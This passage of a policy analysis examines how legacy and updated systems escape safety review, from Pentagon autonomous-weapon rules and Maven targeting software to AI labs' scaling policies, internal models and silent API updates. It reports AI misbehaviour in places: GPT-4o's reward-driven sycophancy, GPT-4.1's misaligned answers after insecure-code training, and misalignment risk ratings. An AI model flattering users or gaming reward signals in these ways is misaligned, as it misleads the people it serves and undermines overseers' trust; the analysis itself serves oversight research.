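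Changing the second version into the third might take one line of code. By then the office has built and tested nearly everything, although the first senior review is supposed to come before formal development. If the office intended to build the third version from the start, it should have sought approval much earlier, because under the directive a weapon with both kinds of mode counts as autonomous. If it decided on the third version only later, it broke no rule, but the reviewers will have to judge a design that is already expensive to change.

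The directive does not cover an unarmed vehicle, however well it navigates or recognises people, until someone mounts a weapon on it.

### Maven and a replaced language model

Targeting software raises a harder problem, because it may never count as a weapon under the directive. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and helps military staff find targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recounts that Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made it a program of record in March 2026. The Pentagon could replace the language model that Maven uses to summarise intelligence.

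If Maven is not a weapon system, the directive doesn't require testing, legal review or senior approval of the replacement. Other Pentagon rules on software and security would still apply.

The opposite view can also reasonably be argued, because the directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that use autonomy to cue possible targets to an operator or to rank selected ones. If Maven and the missiles that its users fire together form one weapon system, engineers should test the new model's effect on critical safety features, and lawyers should review the modification. Even then, the modification would not need senior approval as long as people select the targets.

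A person's approval gives less protection if the software shapes what that person sees. Suppose a military replaces the model that summarizes intelligence about possible targets. When two sources disagree, the old model writes "possible command post", while the new one picks the likelier source and writes "command post". Officers approve more of the new summaries because they look more certain. The replacement has affected which buildings get hit, even though the weapons and the approval procedure are the same.

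The CSIS analysts Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want the Pentagon to count such software as a weapon system because it increasingly contains the decision about what to strike. Their proposed definition covers any agent, in a munition or in software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It would cover a future version of Maven that launched strikes by itself, but it might not cover current uses, in which people approve the targets. The analysts also say that their change would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. This broader wording would be more useful here, but reviewers would still need a way to rank software by its influence on a strike. Otherwise they would have to examine every mapping program in the armed forces.

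A defence official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under Directive 3000.09, a person always stays in the loop when the armed forces use autonomous functions. The directive's 2023 text requires appropriate human judgment but does not guarantee that a person stays in the loop, and it sets out how to approve weapons that choose targets without an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model in such weapons.

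### The Minab strike

The dispute over targeting software became more urgent after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Readers can't tell from this average how carefully people checked each target, because staff can prepare target lists long before a war and many teams can work at once.

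Early in the war, an American strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that it killed about 120 children. NOTUS reports that the strike was a mistake and that outdated data had reportedly labelled the school a military facility. US officials cited in the press also blamed ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

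Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). The public evidence does not establish that a language model helped cause the strike, or that anyone had recently replaced such a model.

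If old data was the main cause, a review of the model alone might have found nothing wrong. Monitoring of a fielded autonomous weapon must cover its data inputs, which is closer to the reported problem. But that requirement is part of the senior review, and targeting software does not need that review if people choose the targets. It is unknown whether such monitoring would have saved the school.

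### Faster fielding in 2026

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo that set the Pentagon a goal of being able to deploy vendors' latest models within 30 days of their public release. If an office's acceptance tests take 45 days, it can meet that goal only by starting the tests before the release or finishing them after the model is in use.

Hegseth also ordered a new policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March, after the company refused to remove contract safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. A vendor's restrictions can limit a legacy system even when no official review does, and the new policy would remove that limit.

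On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. It ordered an updated Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and new buying procedures within 120 days so that the armed forces could rapidly adopt the most advanced models. It also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI, including methods for checking systems as the government maintains them. If those methods are good, they could improve reviews of old software more than a new definition of autonomy would.

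Another clause requires agencies to ensure, through contract terms or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects this to become a requirement in government contracts. The Council on Foreign Relations reads the clause as a ban on "kill switches", punishable by loss of a contract.

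The clause would be an improvement in the case of Maven's replaced model, because Palantir would have to tell the government before replacing the model if the change counted as material. The memorandum doesn't define "material". A contracting officer could also approve the replacement without ordering any tests. The clause doesn't cover replacements that the Pentagon itself requests, which are more likely given its policy of adopting new models quickly.

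The ban on preventing use could also keep old models in service. A vendor that discovers a serious fault in a two-year-old model might want to withdraw it at once, but a strict contract would require it to get permission first. This requirement is reasonable if soldiers are relying on the model in combat, though it makes the government responsible for acting on the vendor's warning.

### The missing revision, and what its annual review would cover

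The 90 days ended on September 3, 2026. The government had still not published a new version in late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua citing the Washington Post. None appears to have followed by early December, so the 2023 directive remains the latest published version. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it, but the public cannot tell whether the next version will treat weapons already in service differently.

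NSPM-11 requires an annual review of the directive, a big change for a document that Human Rights Watch describes as valid for up to ten years. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also promises annual review of "key guidance", but neither provides for an annual review of each weapon.

Suppose the Pentagon approves the radar-hunting drone in 2027, then discovers that such drones are easy to fool and adds a tougher test to the directive at its 2028 annual review. Unless the new text also applies to weapons in service, the drone keeps its 2027 approval and never has to pass the test. After five yearly revisions, the armed forces could be using weapons approved under five different standards. Frequent updates to a rule can therefore increase the number of legacy systems. A short clause setting a deadline for existing weapons to meet each new requirement would prevent this.

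### The argument over speed

The administration argues that slow approval is itself dangerous. NSPM-11 blames earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy" that kept the best technology from soldiers while rivals pressed ahead. CSIS analysts make the military argument in more detail. Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and Russia has fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, and learns from every engagement. The analysts think the American military cannot match that by deliberating and should start experimenting in training exercises that it controls.

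There is also a humanitarian argument for speed. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If so, delaying a better system keeps a worse one in use, just as strict rules for new power plants kept old boilers running.

Speed matters most in defence against drones. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force who refused to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November Hegseth issued a corrected version of guidance meant to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.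 Many of these weapons would already be exempt from the senior review, so their urgency is a poor reason to weaken that review for offensive weapons, even though the task force's position is hard to dispute when a base is under attack.

Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, argued the opposing case in a letter to Hegseth on June 12 (Gallego, 2026). He warned that weaker safeguards or disrupted reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. If such an incident happened in an allied country, the United States might lose its bases or overflight rights there, and he feared that an adversary could therefore try to trigger one by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. He doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse these risks.

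One of the six questions in his letter covered friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". He was right to include it, since an update confined to autonomous weapons could leave the treatment of that software unchanged. He asked for answers by June 26 and had heard nothing back when he spoke to NOTUS the week after writing.

Some people who know the policy well are less worried. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he had drafted it to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions should be updated instead of replaced.

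The argument is hard to settle because the Pentagon doesn't disclose how many weapons have gone through the senior review or how long it took. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review has delayed anything useful or stopped anything dangerous.

### What Congress has required and proposed

Congress gets more of this information than the public does. The Congressional Research Service lists three laws that require the Pentagon to provide it. The defence secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons. Each year through 2029, the secretary must also send them a report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The third law, part of the defence act for fiscal 2026, requires notice of any waiver. These reports could show how often officials use the review, but they would not by themselves reopen the approval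 of an old weapon.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft defence act for fiscal 2027, which it completed on June 10, 2026. Liang reports that the draft would write the existing review into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish it by revising a directive. Systems would have to allow human supervision and intervention, and keep records of the data and logic used to select targets. The draft would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

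Its most useful provision for legacy weapons may be a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. An incident can expose a fault in a weapon of any age, modified or not. In the example of the gun, a record of mistaken engagements would show that they were happening every ten days, which a test of accuracy per object had not revealed. The repository's value would depend on whether targeting software counted as a covered system and whether units reported their own mistakes. Writing the present review into law could also make its exemptions harder to change.

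The House Armed Services Committee approved a version on June 5 that would require the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but would leave more of the details to the department. The House and Senate must agree on a single text before either approach can become law.

Congress would also have to pay for the testing. The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to make sure these systems work as expected against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

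## Company release policies: comparing each model with the last one accepted

When the Pentagon modifies an approved autonomous weapon, officials compare it with the version that passed. AI companies write most of their own review rules, so they have more choice about what to compare a new model with. If a company uses the last model it accepted, the baseline rises with every release. This moving baseline is the fourth escape route, because a series of modest improvements can add up to a far more capable model even though none of them looked like a big step.

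Companies set out these rules in frontier safety frameworks, which describe the catastrophic risks they test for, when they test and how they respond to the results. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later built on them.

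### Ten releases, each slightly better than the last

A company needs a scale to add up small improvements. Anthropic has used "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as more computing power. A model has four times the effective compute of an older one if the older one would have needed four times as much training compute to perform as well.

In a hypothetical case, a company reviews a model in full and then releases ten more, each with 1.3 times the effective compute of the one before. Its rule requires another full review when effective compute at least doubles. The table shows the increase reviewers would see with each of three baselines, and "R" marks a review.

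| Release | Against the previous release | Against the original model | Against the last model fully reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.2 R | 2.2 R |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.9 R | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 3.7 R | 1.7 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 4.8 R | 2.2 R |
| 7 | 1.3 | 6.3 R | 1.3 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 8.2 R | 1.7 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 10.6 R | 2.2 R |
| 10 | 1.3 | 13.8 R | 1.3 |

Reviewers who compare each release with the previous one see a 30% rise in effective compute ten times and never do a full review. But the tenth release has about 14 times (1.3^10) the effective compute of the original.

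If the company always compares new models with the original, the third release needs a review, and so does every release after it. The test then no longer helps the company decide which models deserve the most attention.

Comparing each release with the last fully reviewed model produces three reviews. This baseline also moves, but only after a full review, so the company never releases a model with twice the effective compute of the last one it reviewed without reviewing it first. If each release has r times the effective compute of the previous one, and a review is required at T times the baseline, a review is due every ln T / ln r releases, rounded up.

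A fixed baseline works better for judging whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold for biological and chemical weapons at the point where a model can replace rare experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit (for example, if it had only the best AI models of 2023). OpenAI's 2025 framework measures the help a model gives a novice against the tools available in 2021. Without such a date, a company could argue in 2027 that its model adds little danger because people can already get the same help from 2026 models.

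### Anthropic's earlier rule: fourfold growth or six months

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) compared each model with the last one the company had comprehensively assessed, even if it had released others since. A new assessment was due when effective compute had risen fourfold, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation had accumulated. The company used elapsed time for the second threshold because it could not measure those improvements directly. The executive in charge of the policy could also order an assessment. If none of these conditions applied, the policy required "no further testing".

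The assessment required testers to try the model without its safety training, give it the tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker might use, and forecast how much the results would improve before the next round. The preliminary check that led to it applied to existing models as well as new ones, "as needed", so six months of improvements in prompting could in principle lead to an old model being reassessed.

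The first version of the policy set an interval of three months between rounds of evaluations. Anthropic (2026) recounts that it finished one round three days late in 2024 and then extended the interval to six months, because three months led to rushed work. That reason is plausible, since a hurried tester can easily miss what a model can do, although it looks bad for a company to miss a deadline and then double the interval.

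Whether the fourfold test or the calendar triggered an assessment first depended on the pace of progress. Version 3.4 uses a ninefold rise in effective compute per year as an illustration. At that pace, effective compute triples in six months, so the calendar would trigger the assessment first. At double that pace, effective compute would rise 81-fold in a year, and the fourfold test would come first, in less than four months. Unlike a calendar, a test based on capability triggers assessments sooner when progress accelerates.

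This matters because progress at Anthropic seems to have accelerated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier (reported in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

### The rule since 2026: a schedule and a looser trigger

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the fourfold test. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2.

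Under version 3.4, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all the models the company had publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. For each kind of catastrophic risk, the company has to describe its evidence and safeguards, say how much risk remains, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy gives no number for "significantly". The system card that Anthropic publishes with each new model counts as a public analysis, so each release can raise the baseline for the next. In the ten-release example, Anthropic might never have to publish a separate analysis.

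Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assessed a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low but higher than for earlier models. Mythos Preview was a large advance, and a series of models that reached the same level in smaller steps might have received only system cards.

A model that doesn't get the separate analysis is still assessed for risk in its system card, but that assessment can also have a moving baseline. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged the model's effect on the pace of the company's own research to be "in line with current trends". If the trend is getting steeper, a model can stay in line with it and still speed up research much more than last year's model did.

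For a while Anthropic also used a fixed baseline. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. By then it could no longer rule out with much confidence that its models had reached a threshold for automating research, and its assessments had become more subjective than it liked. In February 2026 it published such a report for Opus 4.6. With a fixed baseline, a company can't avoid a report by releasing models that each improve only slightly on the last, but eventually every new frontier model will need one.

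Williams and Freund see a good reason for part of the 2026 rewrite. Under the old policy, reaching a higher capability threshold could require very burdensome safeguards or even a pause in development, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare a threshold reached. The new policy weakens that incentive by removing the implied promise to pause. This change also weakens the review, because a Risk Report can conclude that the danger is high without stopping a release. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but came to see the reports as a real gain in openness. They still object that Anthropic is largely judging its own work.

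### What the August 2026 report disclosed

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on August 14, 2026, covered its models as of July 15 and disclosed a failure that no trigger based on new models could have caught. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, a software setting meant only for internal use switched off the filters that stop models from giving out dangerous biological information. This affected about 50,000 outside contractors and 133 million exchanges. A later review found no evidence of misuse.

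The safeguards weren't running, which could happen without a new release or a more capable model. Version 3.4 requires each report to discuss noteworthy cases where the company's practices departed from those described in its last report, so the reporting schedule gave Anthropic an occasion to disclose the failure. Constantin (2026) adds in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict.

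The schedule didn't guarantee that anyone would find the fault, though. When Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, the filters were still off, but the company didn't know this and so couldn't report it. The same setting had also switched off the logs.

In the August report, Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk for the first time, and the new rating applied to models people were already using.

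Scheduled reports can cover old models only briefly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes about 60 pages to misalignment, excluding that chapter's appendix, and about one of those pages to models other than the two strongest. That may be enough for misalignment, where weaker models are usually less worrying. It would be a poor way to treat misuse, because an old model with outdated filters can be easier to exploit than a new one. The policy allows the company to analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

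### Two small steps inside the company

One of the two strongest models in the report was not on sale. Anthropic had built two successors to Mythos 5, called Model 1 and Model 2, and used the stronger one, Model 2, heavily for its own work. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been.

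Whether a new model triggers a review can depend on which earlier model it is compared with. 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026) repeats scores, posted by a social media user, on an index of general capability: 158.91 for Mythos Preview, 161.29 for Mythos 5 and 162.79 for Model 2. If a rise of three points were enough to trigger a review, neither step would do so, but the total rise of 3.9 points from Mythos Preview to Model 2 would. The scores have a wide margin of error, so a single step is weak evidence of a real gain.

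The order was different on a test of 449 real research problems from inside the company. Mythos Preview solved 54.8%, Mythos 5 solved 50.3% and Model 2 solved 62.8%. Model 2 scored 12.5 points higher than Mythos 5, the most recent model, but only eight points higher than Mythos Preview, which had the best earlier score. Comparing models "overall" requires deciding which of these tests counts, and under version 3.4 the company makes that decision.

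### Which internal models stay outside

A company can take large risks with a model it never sells. The model may write the code that trains its successors or handle valuable secrets, and employees may use it with fewer filters than customers have. Version 3.4 covers some internal models, and Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier company explained its decisions about such models in a structured way.

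Anthropic must include an internal model in a Risk Report if it determines that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model that the company is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic concludes that the risks significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed, it must also publish an analysis within 30 days, but the policy sets no deadline for reaching that conclusion.

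An internal model can therefore stay out of the reports if it is only slightly riskier than the last one analysed, or if nobody has yet judged it, perhaps because staff regard it as an experiment. The first case is another example of the moving baseline. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic, when asked about Model 2, said it trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release". That is a fair description of research, and publishing a report on each version would be absurd. It also means that the company's intention to release a model is a poor guide to how heavily staff will use it.

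The last kind is a model with much greater knowledge of biological weapons but no greater ability to act alone. The policy's criteria for public models include chemical and biological weapons, but its criteria for internal models cover only misalignment and automated research. Anthropic may have assumed that employees are unlikely to build such weapons. But 50,000 contractors worked without biology filters, so internal access may not always be so narrow.

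Even a model that qualifies can go unreported for months. If Anthropic waits the full six months, its next Risk Report is due in mid-February 2027, so a change made on July 16, 2026 could go unreported for nearly seven months unless it triggers a separate analysis. The report must then review decisions to deploy qualifying models internally between reports. Regulators may hear earlier because California's SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, as Williams and Freund note.

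Outside reviewers have had uneven access to the evidence. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing. METR saw far more when it studied the pace of research at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

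METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but disagrees about the company's early warning threshold, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

### The 14-day wait

By November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated research. The threshold concerns whether AI capabilities are improving at twice the rate the company would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen under those conditions over at least three generations of models. The baseline leaves out years when AI was already helping a lot, so it can't rise as AI takes over more of the research.

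Anthropic reached that conclusion about its future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of November 10 that bases the finding on expected models and the overall rate of progress. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, reported that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both findings can be true. If reviewers looked at only one model at a time, they could keep finding nothing unusual while the company as a whole crossed the threshold.

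On November 30 Anthropic announced that it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at improving later ones. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might get longer.

The two-week wait delays using a finished model to build the next one, which is when an undetected fault could do the most lasting damage. Its value depends on what testers manage to do in that time. The wait applies to only one kind of work, so staff could use the model for other tasks in the meantime. It is also triggered by novelty, since a model that only equals the company's best doesn't advance the frontier and needs no wait, even if its training gave it different faults.

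The public may still learn about the model after the wait is over. If Anthropic concludes on the day training ends that a model is significantly riskier than the rest, it has 30 days to publish its analysis, but it could start using the model to develop successors on day 15.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation to go further, with evaluators embedded in companies and speed limits on AI that improves AI. One of the proposed rules would require companies to assess risk each time they start training a new frontier model or deploy one internally. If lawmakers defined "new" broadly enough, the rule would cover models like Model 2 without anyone first having to judge whether they were significantly riskier.

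### OpenAI, and the release of GPT-4.1

OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first, in May 2024, aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Both companies later replaced these numerical thresholds with judgement, as Anthropic did.

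The version OpenAI published in April 2025 applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold its existing safeguards report doesn't address. Its examples include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, significant changes in how people can use an old model, and minor updates that turn out to be much more capable than expected. Allowing customers to fine-tune an existing model could therefore start a new review. The policy also covers internal agents that substantially raise the capability frontier.

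On paper, this avoids much of the moving-baseline problem, because the main comparison is with a fixed threshold that a series of small gains should eventually reach. But a single safeguards report can cover everything between the "High" threshold and the next one, "Critical", and a model near the top of that range could be far more dangerous than one at the bottom. Someone also has to decide, before the company has fully tested a model, whether it has a plausible chance of reaching the threshold.

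OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card on April 14, 2025, a day before it published this framework. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it would not get a separate card. When the model came to ChatGPT in May, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, added that it introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and did not surpass o3 in intelligence.

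OpenAI had a reasonable case. It had published a system card for the stronger o3, and if safeguards were adequate for o3's abilities, they could well be adequate for a weaker model's. The company also opened a public page of safety test results the day GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT. But developers got GPT-4.1 two days before o3 came out, so Heidecke's comparison in May was with a model that OpenAI had not yet released when GPT-4.1 first launched.

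The bigger weakness is that a less capable model can still behave worse. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that the testing company SplxAI had found GPT-4.1 more likely than the older GPT-4o to drift off topic and to allow deliberate misuse. The researcher Owain Evans found that GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers more often than GPT-4o after training on insecure code. Neither result shows that GPT-4.1 was catastrophically dangerous, but both show why being no smarter than the company's best model is a poor reason to skip publishing a safety assessment, especially when customers are replacing GPT-4o and will want to know how the two differ.

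### Google DeepMind, and older models that drop out

Under the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model for its first external deployment. It also assesses later versions of the model that have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, until it retires the model or deploys a more capable one.

The last condition can exempt a model that people still use. Suppose a bank builds its customer service on a Google model, and Google releases a stronger one but keeps the older one available. If Google then gives the older model a web browsing tool, the framework no longer calls for another assessment of it, even though the tool could make misuse easier. Google might well test the change anyway. The assumption seems to be that the strongest model poses the most risk. That model often does have the most dangerous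 capabilities, but an older one may have weaker safeguards.

The framework also covers large-scale internal deployments of models that reach certain thresholds for AI research. Google DeepMind reviews the safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before the deployment. This review happens earlier than the publication required by Anthropic's 30-day rule, though the public may not see the result.

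A company also has to decide what counts as a deployment. In March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public and published its model card about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that a card would come with general availability. A person who misuses an experimental model can do the same harm as with a finished one, even if there is some logic in trying a product before finishing its documentation.

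### Competitors as the baseline

A company can also compare its model with those its rivals already sell. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

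Anthropic makes a similar allowance for what it calls marginal risk, the risk its own models add to what others already impose. This is sensible for a single release, since withholding a model protects few people if criminals can get the same help from a rival's product. But if two companies take turns releasing models 10% riskier than the other's latest, the tenth release is 2.6 times as risky as the starting point, even though each company can truthfully say that each of its releases added little risk.

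Version 3.4 guards against this in two ways. Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is limited. And when that limited contribution is a major reason for a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board, must approve the report. These rules can't stop the spiral by themselves, but they make it harder for the company to overlook the total risk.

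### The EU Code of Practice

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter requires developers of the most powerful models to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They must update the report when they have reason to think this justification no longer holds. That can happen after a serious incident, or when the developer trains the model further, adds tools or gives it more computing time to answer. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must update the report before the change reaches the market.

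This is a better baseline than the last release because the developer has to ask whether its original argument still holds. Ten small changes could together defeat that argument even if none would alone.

The code also requires each developer to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. This doesn't apply if the model and its use haven't changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Once a model is no longer among the developer's most capable, the six-month schedule stops applying, but the developer must still update any report that no longer holds.

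| Framework | What starts a review | Baseline | Models already released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | Last model comprehensively assessed | Checked as needed |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Three to six months, or a significantly more capable model | All models publicly analysed | All public models, in every scheduled report |
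| OpenAI, April 2025 | A deployment that might reach a danger threshold | The threshold and the existing safeguards report | Reviewed after significant changes |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | First external deployment, or a materially better version | Earlier version of the model | Duty ends once a more capable model is out |
| EU Code, July 2025 | A weakened justification, or six months | The accepted justification | Six-monthly updates for the most capable only |

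The exception for "similarly safe or safer" models works much like the 510(k) route for American medical devices. The developer picks a safe reference model and compares the new model with it separately for each risk. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer also must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any difference in its design or safeguards that would make it more dangerous. If the new model qualifies, the developer can skip independent outside evaluation for that risk, as well as the six-monthly update.

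The code limits the chains of comparison that caused trouble with hip implants. A reference model must itself have completed the full assessment, unless it was already on the market when the code appeared in July 2025. A newer model that qualified only because it resembled a reference model therefore can't become the reference for the next one, and a developer that releases ten slightly stronger models has to compare each one with the same fully assessed model. The exception for older models is a grandfather clause and a weak point, because a developer can use one of them as a reference without ever having done the full assessment. The developer must at least know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

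If a reference model later turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to find another one or put the newer model through the full process. A similar rule for medical devices could have dealt with devices cleared by comparison with a predicate that was later recalled. Six months is a long time to keep selling an AI model after losing the main evidence that it is safe, but the developer can't rely on the comparison indefinitely.

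## Changes that reviewers and users do not see

Customers and outside reviewers often don't know when a company alters its model. Such silent updates are the fifth escape route, and they make some of the others harder to close, since an agency can't add up small changes it never hears about.

### What a model name guarantees

The benefits agency's assistant sends each claim file to the vendor's API, the interface through which one company's software uses another's. Each request includes a model name, but the vendor decides which weights that name refers to and can replace them at any time without a change to the agency's code.

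Vendors usually offer two kinds of model name. A general name points to whichever version the vendor currently recommends. A fixed name, which often includes a date, points to a version that is supposed to stay the same. Choosing a fixed name is called version pinning.

An AI model can change greatly while keeping the same general name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

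Even a model name with a version number can be redirected to a different model. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has about twice as many weights. Together published the switch in its changelog, but a customer who never read the changelog could have missed it. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, had detected the change from outside by monitoring the model's answers.

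At best, pinning a model fixes its weights. The vendor can still change the filters, the hidden instructions, or the hardware and software that run the model. The vendor can also quantize the model, storing its weights as less precise numbers to save money. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone found the faults. At the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and no new model was involved.

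Pinned versions also expire. In 2023 OpenAI kept its dated versions of GPT-4 for only a few months, then made developers move to a newer one. Pinning therefore mostly delays the change, but the agency learns when the old version will disappear and can test the replacement first, so an update that would have gone unnoticed can trigger a review. The agency still has to trust the vendor that the pinned version stayed the same, whereas an office that runs downloaded weights on its own computers can check that the file hasn't changed.

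### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-documented case of an update that went wrong is one OpenAI made to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Most of what follows comes from *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), in which OpenAI is unusually frank about its mistakes.

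OpenAI had already made several major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For each one, it trained the model further, partly through reinforcement learning, using reward signals to score its answers. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

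Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them.

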